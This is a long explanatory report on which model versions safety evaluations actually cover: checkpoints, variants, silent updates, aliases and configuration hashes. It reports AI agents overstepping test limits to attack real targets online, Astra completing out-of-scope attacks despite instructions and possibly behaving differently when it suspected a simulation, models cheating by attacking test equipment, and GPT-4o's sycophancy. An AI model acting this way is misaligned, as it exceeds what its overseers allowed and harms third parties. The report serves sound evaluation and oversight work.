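Anthropic states that it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, a model from 2026, on the final snapshot, but it gives some dangerous-capability figures as the highest score across several snapshots. If three successive snapshots score 31, 38 and 35 on a test of hacking, and the developer releases the last one, reporting 38 slightly overstates the released model's risk, which is safer than understating it. However, the published figures may not describe any single model, since the highest hacking score and the highest biology score can come from different snapshots. A reader who wants to know what the released version can do also needs that version's scores. If the final snapshot is not among those tested, the highest score can also miss capabilities gained after the last test.

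Outsiders can test a named checkpoint only if they have access to it. In their 2026 survey, Abraham and Bucknall therefore count a safety document as bound to a snapshot only if it names an unchanging identifier that customers can call through the provider's API. The near-final checkpoint of o1 has a name but doesn't meet this standard, because OpenAI did not sell it. Of the nine providers they studied, seven published numerical safety results and six compared the safety of different versions. The main problem is that the documents usually lack the identifier somebody else would need to run the same test on the same model.

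### Testing the release or leaving a margin

A developer can defend its safety results in two ways. It can stop changing the model, run every test on that exact version and release it unaltered. Or it can test an earlier checkpoint and release a later one only if the earlier results leave a large enough safety margin for any capabilities the model may have gained since.

Testing the exact release is easier to explain and check. If the hash of the tested weights matches the hash of the released weights, nobody has to argue about how much the model changed. But the developer has to wait for the slowest test, and any late correction restarts the wait. A strict rule could make products less safe if engineers left a known fault alone because fixing it would mean another month of red teaming. The rule also pressures testers to finish quickly.

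Using an earlier checkpoint avoids the wait but requires an estimate. Let *s* be the earlier checkpoint's score on a test of some dangerous ability, *g* the largest gain that the model could plausibly have made before release, and *T* the score at which the developer would consider it too dangerous. The developer can rely on the earlier test only if

*s* + *g* < *T*.

As an invented example, suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 30, the threshold is 50 and the largest plausible gain is 25. The total, 55, is above the threshold, so the condition fails and the developer has to test the final model. If the developer could show that the gain would not exceed 15, the total would be at most 45 and the earlier result would be enough.

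Almost all the difficulty is in estimating *g*. A developer could do so by running the same tests on the near-final and final checkpoints of its past models and comparing the scores. The eight points that o1 gained on SWE-bench Verified are one such observation. But a few past cases don't establish a maximum, and a new training method may produce a larger jump than any before it.

The gain can also be large without any deep change in the model. When METR tested an early checkpoint of o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100, and 42 of those failures are spurious in this way, a little more training in tool use could raise its score from 40 to as much as 82. "Incremental" post-training is therefore weak evidence that *g* is small, particularly when the training improves how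 the model follows instructions.

The condition also assumes a numerical threshold for danger, which often doesn't exist. For o1, OpenAI used test scores only as indicators, and the Safety Advisory Group used its judgement to decide the final rating. A developer can still apply the same reasoning by writing down how much improvement would change the rating and why it doesn't expect that much. OpenAI did neither in the o1 card. It may have had a wide margin in mind, at least for hacking, but readers had to infer that.

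The best practical arrangement is probably close to what OpenAI did with o3-mini. The developer runs the slow human studies on a late checkpoint and repeats all the automated tests on the final one. If the automated scores have barely moved, the human results are likely to hold. If they have jumped, the developer repeats the human studies or delays the release. This arrangement would be more convincing if the developer published in advance how large a jump would trigger the repeat.

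### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

All of this depends on measuring the difference between two checkpoints, which takes more runs than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attempt a 32-step cyberattack on a simulated network. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

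The observed success rate doubled, but chance could explain the difference. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that two equally good checkpoints would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six. Only a split of four and five is more even, and it would occur about 63% of the time. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.37, which means that equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

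The checkpoints may still have differed in capability, because the results are consistent with both a large improvement and none. With ten runs each, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The eight-point rise between versions of o1 is smaller but is much stronger evidence of a real change, because SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If the tasks are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size only about once in a hundred comparisons.

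The comparison is also informative about the checkpoints only if both had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. ARC Prize found that the same preview of o3 scored nearly 12 points higher with more computing power. A newer checkpoint with a larger budget might therefore score higher without being more capable.

A developer that relied on the margin condition could not dismiss the Mythos result as statistically insignificant. A significance test limits the risk of reporting a false difference, but missing a real one is more dangerous in a safety review. A 30-point rise belongs among the plausible values of *g* until enough runs have been done to rule it out. The older checkpoint's score is uncertain too, so a careful reviewer would use the upper end of its interval for *s*, which is 65%, more than double the 30% that the institute observed.

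## Which variant outside evaluators receive

Sometimes the tested model differs from the public one on purpose. Outside evaluators, as well as OpenAI's own testers, often want a helpful-only variant, or one without its safety classifiers, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. They need the production configuration, with every safeguard in place, to find out what customers can obtain. OpenAI wants both kinds of outside evidence. It wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help confirm its claims about capabilities and mitigations.

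Safeguards normally restrict what users can get from a model without adding to its abilities. If a model without safeguards fails at a dangerous task, the public version will therefore probably fail too, provided the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough computing power. If the model without safeguards succeeds, customers may or may not be able to get the same result from the public version. When testers use the production configuration, a success shows that ordinary users can obtain the dangerous result, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that a classifier blocked the request.

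### Matching the variant to the question

| Safety question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Helpful-only variant without classifiers |
| Does the model overstep its instructions when nobody asks it to? | Ordinary variant, with and without classifiers |
| What can a customer obtain? | Released snapshot in its production configuration |
| How much does one safeguard help? | The same snapshot with and without that safeguard |
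| What could go wrong inside the company? | Most capable internal model, with the safeguards that staff work under |

A helpful-only variant is a poor choice for testing whether a model oversteps its instructions, because the training that removed its refusals may also have changed how it treats other limits. Evaluators of internal risk need models that the public may never see. Each developer participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

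The production configuration also varies between users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra, its flagship model, to be able to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter rules to users under 18. An evaluator with an ordinary adult account therefore learns only what such an account can obtain, while a customer with special access to hacking features may obtain much more.

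OpenAI also ran one test in the card with and without a safeguard, a written policy on when to ask the user's permission. Users get this policy by default. The test put models to work in simulated offices and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but hardly changed Astra's, so an evaluator can't assume that a safeguard's effect on one model will be the same on the next.

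Some faults appear only in the finished product. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two weaknesses but at first thought the product's other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. They then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. Testing the model alone could not have shown whether the protections held.

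A developer can give an evaluator two versions of a model instead of choosing one. For its evaluation in June 2026, METR received both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An evaluator with both versions can see whether a low score comes from the model itself or from its safeguards.

### The UK institute's tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests hacking ability without the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July 2026, it discovered that agents in one of these tests had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.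 The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left online. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI stressed that the configurations it had tested were not commercially available. OpenAI (2026) likewise wrote on 4 August that the incidents had occurred under "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment".

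This is a good answer to a customer who wonders whether the public version of Sol would do the same, since that version has classifiers meant to block such activity. It is less reassuring about the model itself, because a classifier can stop an action but doesn't explain why the model attempted it. Nobody had told these agents to deceive anyone. Outside ordinary deployment, developers also run models internally, and trusted partners may get them with fewer safeguards. AISI warned of harm from capable agents in those settings, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that same month during one of OpenAI's own tests.

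The test also had unusual conditions besides the missing classifiers. AISI had allowed internet access without telling the agents how they could use it, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains their behaviour, because some agents overstepped even with the right instructions. To find out how much the classifiers mattered, AISI would have to repeat the test with the classifiers on and everything else unchanged.

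In September AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. It had tested the model entirely in simulation and again without cyber classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

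These figures are hard to reconcile with the system card, in which OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, models facing very hard hacking problems could cheat by attacking the surrounding test equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. The difference between the tasks is a likelier explanation for the conflicting results than AISI's removal of the classifiers, because OpenAI also ran its test without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of shortcut in OpenAI's test but not the kind in AISI's. The two teams may also have tested different checkpoints. OpenAI cautions that a zero rate on its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and AISI's result suggests that this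 caution was justified.

AISI's next major result, in December, came from a test of models' ability to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had not planted a route for an attacker to find, and it expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The tested models lacked the guardrails of the public versions.

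AISI thought the models could probably do more than this test had shown. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These statements are compatible, because AISI was describing what the models could do with more computing or better tools, while Haigh was describing real networks, whose security staff might notice an intruder. The simulated network had no such staff, and an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Neither statement is an estimate of what an ordinary ChatGPT customer could do. A company planning its defences should still take the result seriously, because an attacker may get past OpenAI's safeguards or use another model that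 has none.

### The dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessments

An evaluator inside a company has many more versions to choose from, including checkpoints that the company will never release. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations, offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

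The four organisations got different assignments. METR was to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, using checkpoints from that run. Transluce was to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire was to study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had the broadest question. It would send six people for four months to assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

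1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, records and monitoring systems. Apollo accepted access limited to agreed claims, specific models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI could withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it was unfavourable. It would also choose which employees Apollo could speak to.

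Critics immediately objected that this was not what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's control over staff interviews and to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but wrote that the access was "nothing like employee level". He also noted that none of the four organisations would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

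In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment" as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) includes both statements. Chen added that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which follows TechCrunch's reporting, notes that neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not explain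 which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

Meinke and Chen may agree about what Apollo had been given so far, since Meinke objected to a limit on the "full" scope and Chen defended the "initial" access. If the single run was only a starting point, OpenAI's position is reasonable, and a close study of one run could well be more useful than a hurried look at ten. If it was the limit, Meinke has the better case, because OpenAI had announced that Apollo would get more than one model. Chen's emphasis on the size of the run doesn't answer this complaint, because OpenAI had promised the largest run to METR, whose assignment was about that run.

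Apollo's claims also need different evidence. Records from one run could help show whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but not whether models ever attempted it during internal use, because staff use other models and later checkpoints. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit and outside critic, argued in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims", and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it had reached no conclusion. The talks could still prove that prediction wrong. But if Apollo has access to only one run and finds nothing alarming, its finding will apply to that run and not to OpenAI's models in general.

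### What an evaluator needs to know, and what it can check

To state what its results apply to, an evaluator needs to know which checkpoint and variant it tested, when it ran the tests, which safeguards were active, and whether the developer trained the model further afterwards. Most evaluators access the model through an API and depend on the developer for much of this information.

Outside evaluators can partly check which variant they received by testing it. If a supposedly helpful-only variant keeps refusing harmful requests, the developer has supplied the wrong variant or trained it badly. If it complies, evaluators know that its refusals are weak, but not whether the training that weakened them also made the model less capable. It is harder to check whether classifiers are off. A blocked request shows that some safeguard is active, but an answered one doesn't show that all of them are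 off, since a classifier may have missed that request or may cover a different subject.

Without the weights, an evaluator can't compare hashes, but it can record the model's identifier and the dates of its tests, then repeat a few tests at the end to look for changes made in the meantime. After release, it can run the same tests on the public snapshot. This works only for the ordinary variant, because the developer doesn't normally sell a helpful-only one. An evaluator also can't test the effects of training that hasn't happened yet, so it needs the developer to report any later changes or give it the final version.

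The same information is needed about older models used for comparison. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June therefore can't assume that the Sol figures in the September card describe the same version.

Embedded evaluators are better placed, because they could in principle trace a checkpoint through the training records and compute its hash themselves. In October, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, which would make this tracing much easier. Under the November terms, however, Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment, Infobae reports, and relies on records that OpenAI keeps and can withhold for the permitted reasons.

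An evaluator may also know a fact that it isn't free to publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the released model had three more weeks of training than the checkpoint Apollo examined. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed both facts at the top of the post, along with the two versions it had received.

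Evaluators could make their results easier to interpret by separating what they observed from what the developer told them. In a hypothetical report, they might write: "We tested the model from 3 to 14 August. It answered requests that the public version refuses. The developer told us that this was the final checkpoint and that all cyber classifiers were off, and we could not confirm either statement." A board member could then see which parts of the result depend on the developer's statements.

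## Changes made after release under the same name

Even if an evaluator knows exactly which version it tested, the result is reliable only while that version stays in use. After release, the developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or send some questions to a different model, all under the approved name. Because the developer has not announced a new model, the approval stays in place, though it may no longer apply to the system people are using.

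A released model can change under the same name at any of the three layers that Abraham and Bucknall distinguish: the weights, the system around them and the surface through which people reach the model. Abraham and Bucknall count a change in the amount of computing used for each answer as a system change, and a mid-session switch of models as a surface change.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented change to a model's weights was made to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published its fullest account a week after the change, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI reported that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, all under the same name.

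OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to sample questions, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In April 2025, the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what pleases them). People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

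Before releasing the updated model, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests, which can block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

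OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users and decided to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the new model's responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had covered the old model, the new model, the new model with revised instructions and the old model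 again. During each switch, two users could get different versions at the same time.

Sam Altman announced the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, posting that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. The same day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and subtle changes to how the model responds. Neither notice identified the new version. The update therefore still counts as silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because a provider must link a change to a named version as well as a date to avoid making a silent update.

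A fuller notice would have been of limited help, because OpenAI could not have warned users about a fault it had not recognised. It had admitted a similar difficulty in August 2024, when it told users that people tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o but that it was still researching how to describe the difference. Reviewers can learn from a dated notice that they need to re-examine their approval, but they can't rely on it to learn what to look for.

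According to Neowin, OpenAI put the April update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT but not in the API, so researchers who had tested a dated snapshot through the API could still repeat their work on it. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore seem to overstate the effect when they write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning. The results in doubt were those for the chatbot, which most people used.

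OpenAI promised afterwards to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to tell users about even subtle updates. Five weeks later, on 6 June, it announced it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had deployed it less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, so a customer who relied on them would have learned of the new version only when OpenAI removed it.

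### Prompts, routing and thinking time

OpenAI can change a model's behaviour much faster by changing the system around it, as it did with the Sunday-night fix to GPT-4o. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with a new system prompt.

Routing can change which model answers a question. In 2025 ChatGPT was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even when the user had selected a different one. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations and began routing them to it instead, because it would answer more quickly. A tester who sent the same distressed message through the same menu option in September and November would have tested two different models. OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 Instant did just as well on these questions, but the September test could not have established that.

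A provider can change how a released model performs by changing its settings, without changing its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer in its Standard and Light modes, because users preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly reduced the time in Extended mode, which people choose for hard problems. It corrected the error on 4 February and only then listed the change in its release notes. Anyone who tested the model's hacking ability in Extended mode during those 25 days could have underestimated what it could do before and after that period. A disclosure rule could not have prompted earlier notice of the mistake, because a provider can only report changes it knows it has made.

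Outsiders know least about changes to safety classifiers. OpenAI's release notes from July 2024 to August 2026 contain no dated entry for one. The notes mainly cover models, so OpenAI may well have made many such changes without listing them. It has a good reason to keep the details private, because a public list of what its filters have started or stopped blocking would help attackers. But a board or regulator could receive the list in confidence.

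### The chatbot and the programming interface

A provider can also run different configurations in different products at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall found seven companies that offered both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for programmers.

OpenAI offers programmers an alias called "chat-latest", which points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias to a new snapshot on 6 August 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. A researcher can use the alias to study something close to the current chatbot, but can't count on it pointing to the same model a month later.

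The safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. In its own app, DeepSeek combines the model with web search, file reading and a safety check. It opened these features to API customers on 13 November 2026, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*. The safety check reviews the model's inputs and outputs, but for API customers it runs only if they switch it on. A good result from DeepSeek's app is therefore weak evidence about another company's product that uses the same model without the check. Microsoft's cloud service adds a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a refusal on Microsoft's service may come from the filter.

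Some substitutions happen during a single session. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has switched paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI announced this, but users could not select the smaller model by name from the menu. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions through ChatGPT could pass the limit halfway and report the combined results of two models as one score.

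### The name deepseek-chat

Abraham and Bucknall's example of a moving alias, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months:

| Date of upgrade | Version behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
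| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

The versions lasted about two months on average, but V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week. Some upgrades fixed flaws, such as V3.1-Terminus, which mixed Chinese and English less often. Others made the model much more capable, such as the March 2025 upgrade, which raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. Programmers received each upgrade without changing their code, which is the main appeal of an alias.

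DeepSeek gave a date and a version for every upgrade, so a reader can work out which model somebody tested under this name in, say, April 2025. In that respect its record is better than OpenAI's for GPT-4o. But none of the ten entries includes a safety test result. They give scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions, which don't show whether each new version refused dangerous requests as reliably as the last.

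In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name to yet another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. The replacement name, "deepseek-v4-flash", looks like it refers to one particular version. But on 31 July, DeepSeek began serving a retrained model under that name in the API and left the models in its app and website unchanged. On 10 September, it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

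A name containing "v4" had therefore pointed to three different models in under five months. DeepSeek reported a score of 76.7 on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, for the July model and 88.1 for the September one, though it may not have run the test in exactly the same way both times. A customer who approved "deepseek-v4-flash" in August based on the first score would still have had good reason to review it again in September.

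### When a safety claim stays bound

Ristea and Mavroudis's notion of a bound claim gives an exact account of what went wrong with these names. Formally, it rests on a mapping from identifiers to configurations, which they call a resolution:

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

*I* is the set of identifiers, *S* is the set of configurations, and the symbol ⊥ stands for an identifier that leads nowhere. With *r*(*i*; *c*) again standing for the configuration that name *i* leads to in context *c*, stability over a set of contexts *C* means:

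stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) ⇔ there is one *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A safety claim about the system called *i*, meant for use in *C*, is bound if

stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The second condition, that the name still gives access to a model, excludes retired names. If "deepseek-chat" now returns only an error, the name is stable, but nobody can use it to find the model that an old test describes.

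Stability depends on the choice of *C*. From April to July 2025, "deepseek-chat" pointed only to V3-0324, so a claim about the model's refusals could be bound for those four months, but over the whole of 2025 the name pointed to six versions, and the same claim would be unbound. The four-month claim also requires that DeepSeek did not change the system prompt or any filters during that time, which its change log does not establish.

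A tester can always make a claim safer by narrowing *C*, for example to the afternoon of the test, but a board that approves a model wants to rely on its decision for months. The board's *C* therefore includes future dates, and nobody can verify at the time of the vote that the name will still refer to the same configuration on those dates. The approval depends on the provider's promise to leave the system unchanged or report any changes. If the provider later changes the configuration under the same name, the claim behind the approval becomes unbound, even if the test was excellent and the new configuration is equally safe.

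Conflicting test results are harder to explain when a model can change under the same name. Suppose one laboratory finds that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and three months later another finds that a model with the same name refuses 80%. The first laboratory may have made a mistake, the second may have used a different method, or the provider may have changed the system. A stable identifier would rule out the last explanation. Without one, the laboratories could spend weeks comparing methods when the cause was a new system prompt.

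Regulators face the same problem when they investigate harm. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded a correction. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the fault. A regulator can test whether the current system still produces such images, but to show that the correction worked, it would also need to run the same test on the faulty version.

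### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some responses from OpenAI's API include an identifier more detailed than a snapshot's name, a short code called "system_fingerprint" that the company introduced to help programmers get repeatable answers. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI described the code as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. It wrote that the code would change if the programmer altered the request or if OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its infrastructure, which might happen "a few times a year". If that were still accurate, an evaluator could record the code and later check whether anything had changed.

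Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve this purpose. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from one American account and kept the prompt and all settings the same, so nothing on their side should have made the code change. The settings included a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most likely next word, and a fixed seed, the number that controls any remaining random choices.

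| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The four dated names are snapshots, which OpenAI is supposed to keep fixed, but they also produced dozens of codes each. If *p*ₖ is the share of responses that carry code *k*, the probability that two randomly chosen responses carry the same code is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, which can't exceed the largest share. Even for the steadiest name, two responses from these two months would therefore match at most 18.8% of the time. A mismatch is the normal result, so it is useless to an evaluator as a warning.

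Still, the code seems to depend partly on the model and partly on something that varies between requests for the same model. "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" had 121 codes in common, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the first name was an alias for the second. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no codes with each other or with any other name in the study.

That second part is unlikely to be the weights. If the 223 codes for "gpt-4.1" had replaced one another in turn, OpenAI would have been changing the model more than three times a day. It probably ran many combinations of hardware and software side by side, each with its own code. An earlier post on OpenAI's developer forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, reported two codes in four requests to an older model. Ristea and Mavroudis say the codes both rotate among existing values and drift over time,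 but their tables give only totals for the whole period, which can't separate the two patterns.

Ristea and Mavroudis also acknowledge that OpenAI has not publicly documented the field's precise meaning. Their results therefore justify concluding that it can't serve as a stable reference, but they don't establish that OpenAI altered the weights of a dated snapshot or that any model became less safe. The two researchers go somewhat further in writing that the figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. That is true if every difference in hardware or software counts, but their definition counts only materially different configurations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these differences were material.

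Answers can also differ when the code is the same. In a 2023 demonstration by OpenAI, five identical requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same code produced four different short news items about Mars. OpenAI had warned that some randomness would remain. An evaluator could test whether the codes matter for safety by sending a set of dangerous requests many times and comparing the refusal rates under different codes. Ristea and Mavroudis could not make this comparison because they used a single prompt and analysed only the codes.

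OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API, so customers who use that API no longer receive even this unreliable sign that something behind a model's name may have changed.

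## Records that tie a safety approval to one version

OpenAI's customers can only look for signs of a change from outside, but OpenAI can record exactly which weights, prompts and classifiers it tested and compare them with the ones it serves. Programmers already do this for ordinary software, and an AI developer could borrow most of the tools it needs from them: a permanent identifier for each version, hashes of the weights and the rest of the configuration, a signed list of components, a log of changes, and a release check that blocks anything not on the approved list.

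### From an identifier to a release check

A permanent identifier is the easiest of these to provide. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which the Stanford research centre CRFM published with OpenAI's answers to its questions, each dated OpenAI snapshot "stays frozen". But a fixed name usually covers little more than the weights. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the public documents of six companies that sell access to models and found that four offer fixed names. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that the model behind such a name will not change, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights, so a hash of the weights would have shown no difference.

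A developer can catch such a change by hashing every component. Programmers do something similar with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each outside package that a program uses, usually with its hash. If someone replaces a package but keeps its version number, the hashes no longer match and the installer rejects it. For an AI service, the list would cover the weights, system prompt, classifiers, tools, routing rules, settings and serving software. If *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ are their hashes in a fixed order, the developer can write them one after another (‖) and apply the hash function *H* to the result:

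*C* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₙ)

*C* is the configuration hash, and it changes if any component changes.

The developer also has to decide what to hash. If a system prompt includes the current date, a hash of the complete prompt changes every day. Hashing the template, with a blank where the date goes, avoids this. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) proposes a format for preserving evidence about decisions made with AI. Each record must state which data a hash covers and how the software arranged the data before hashing them.

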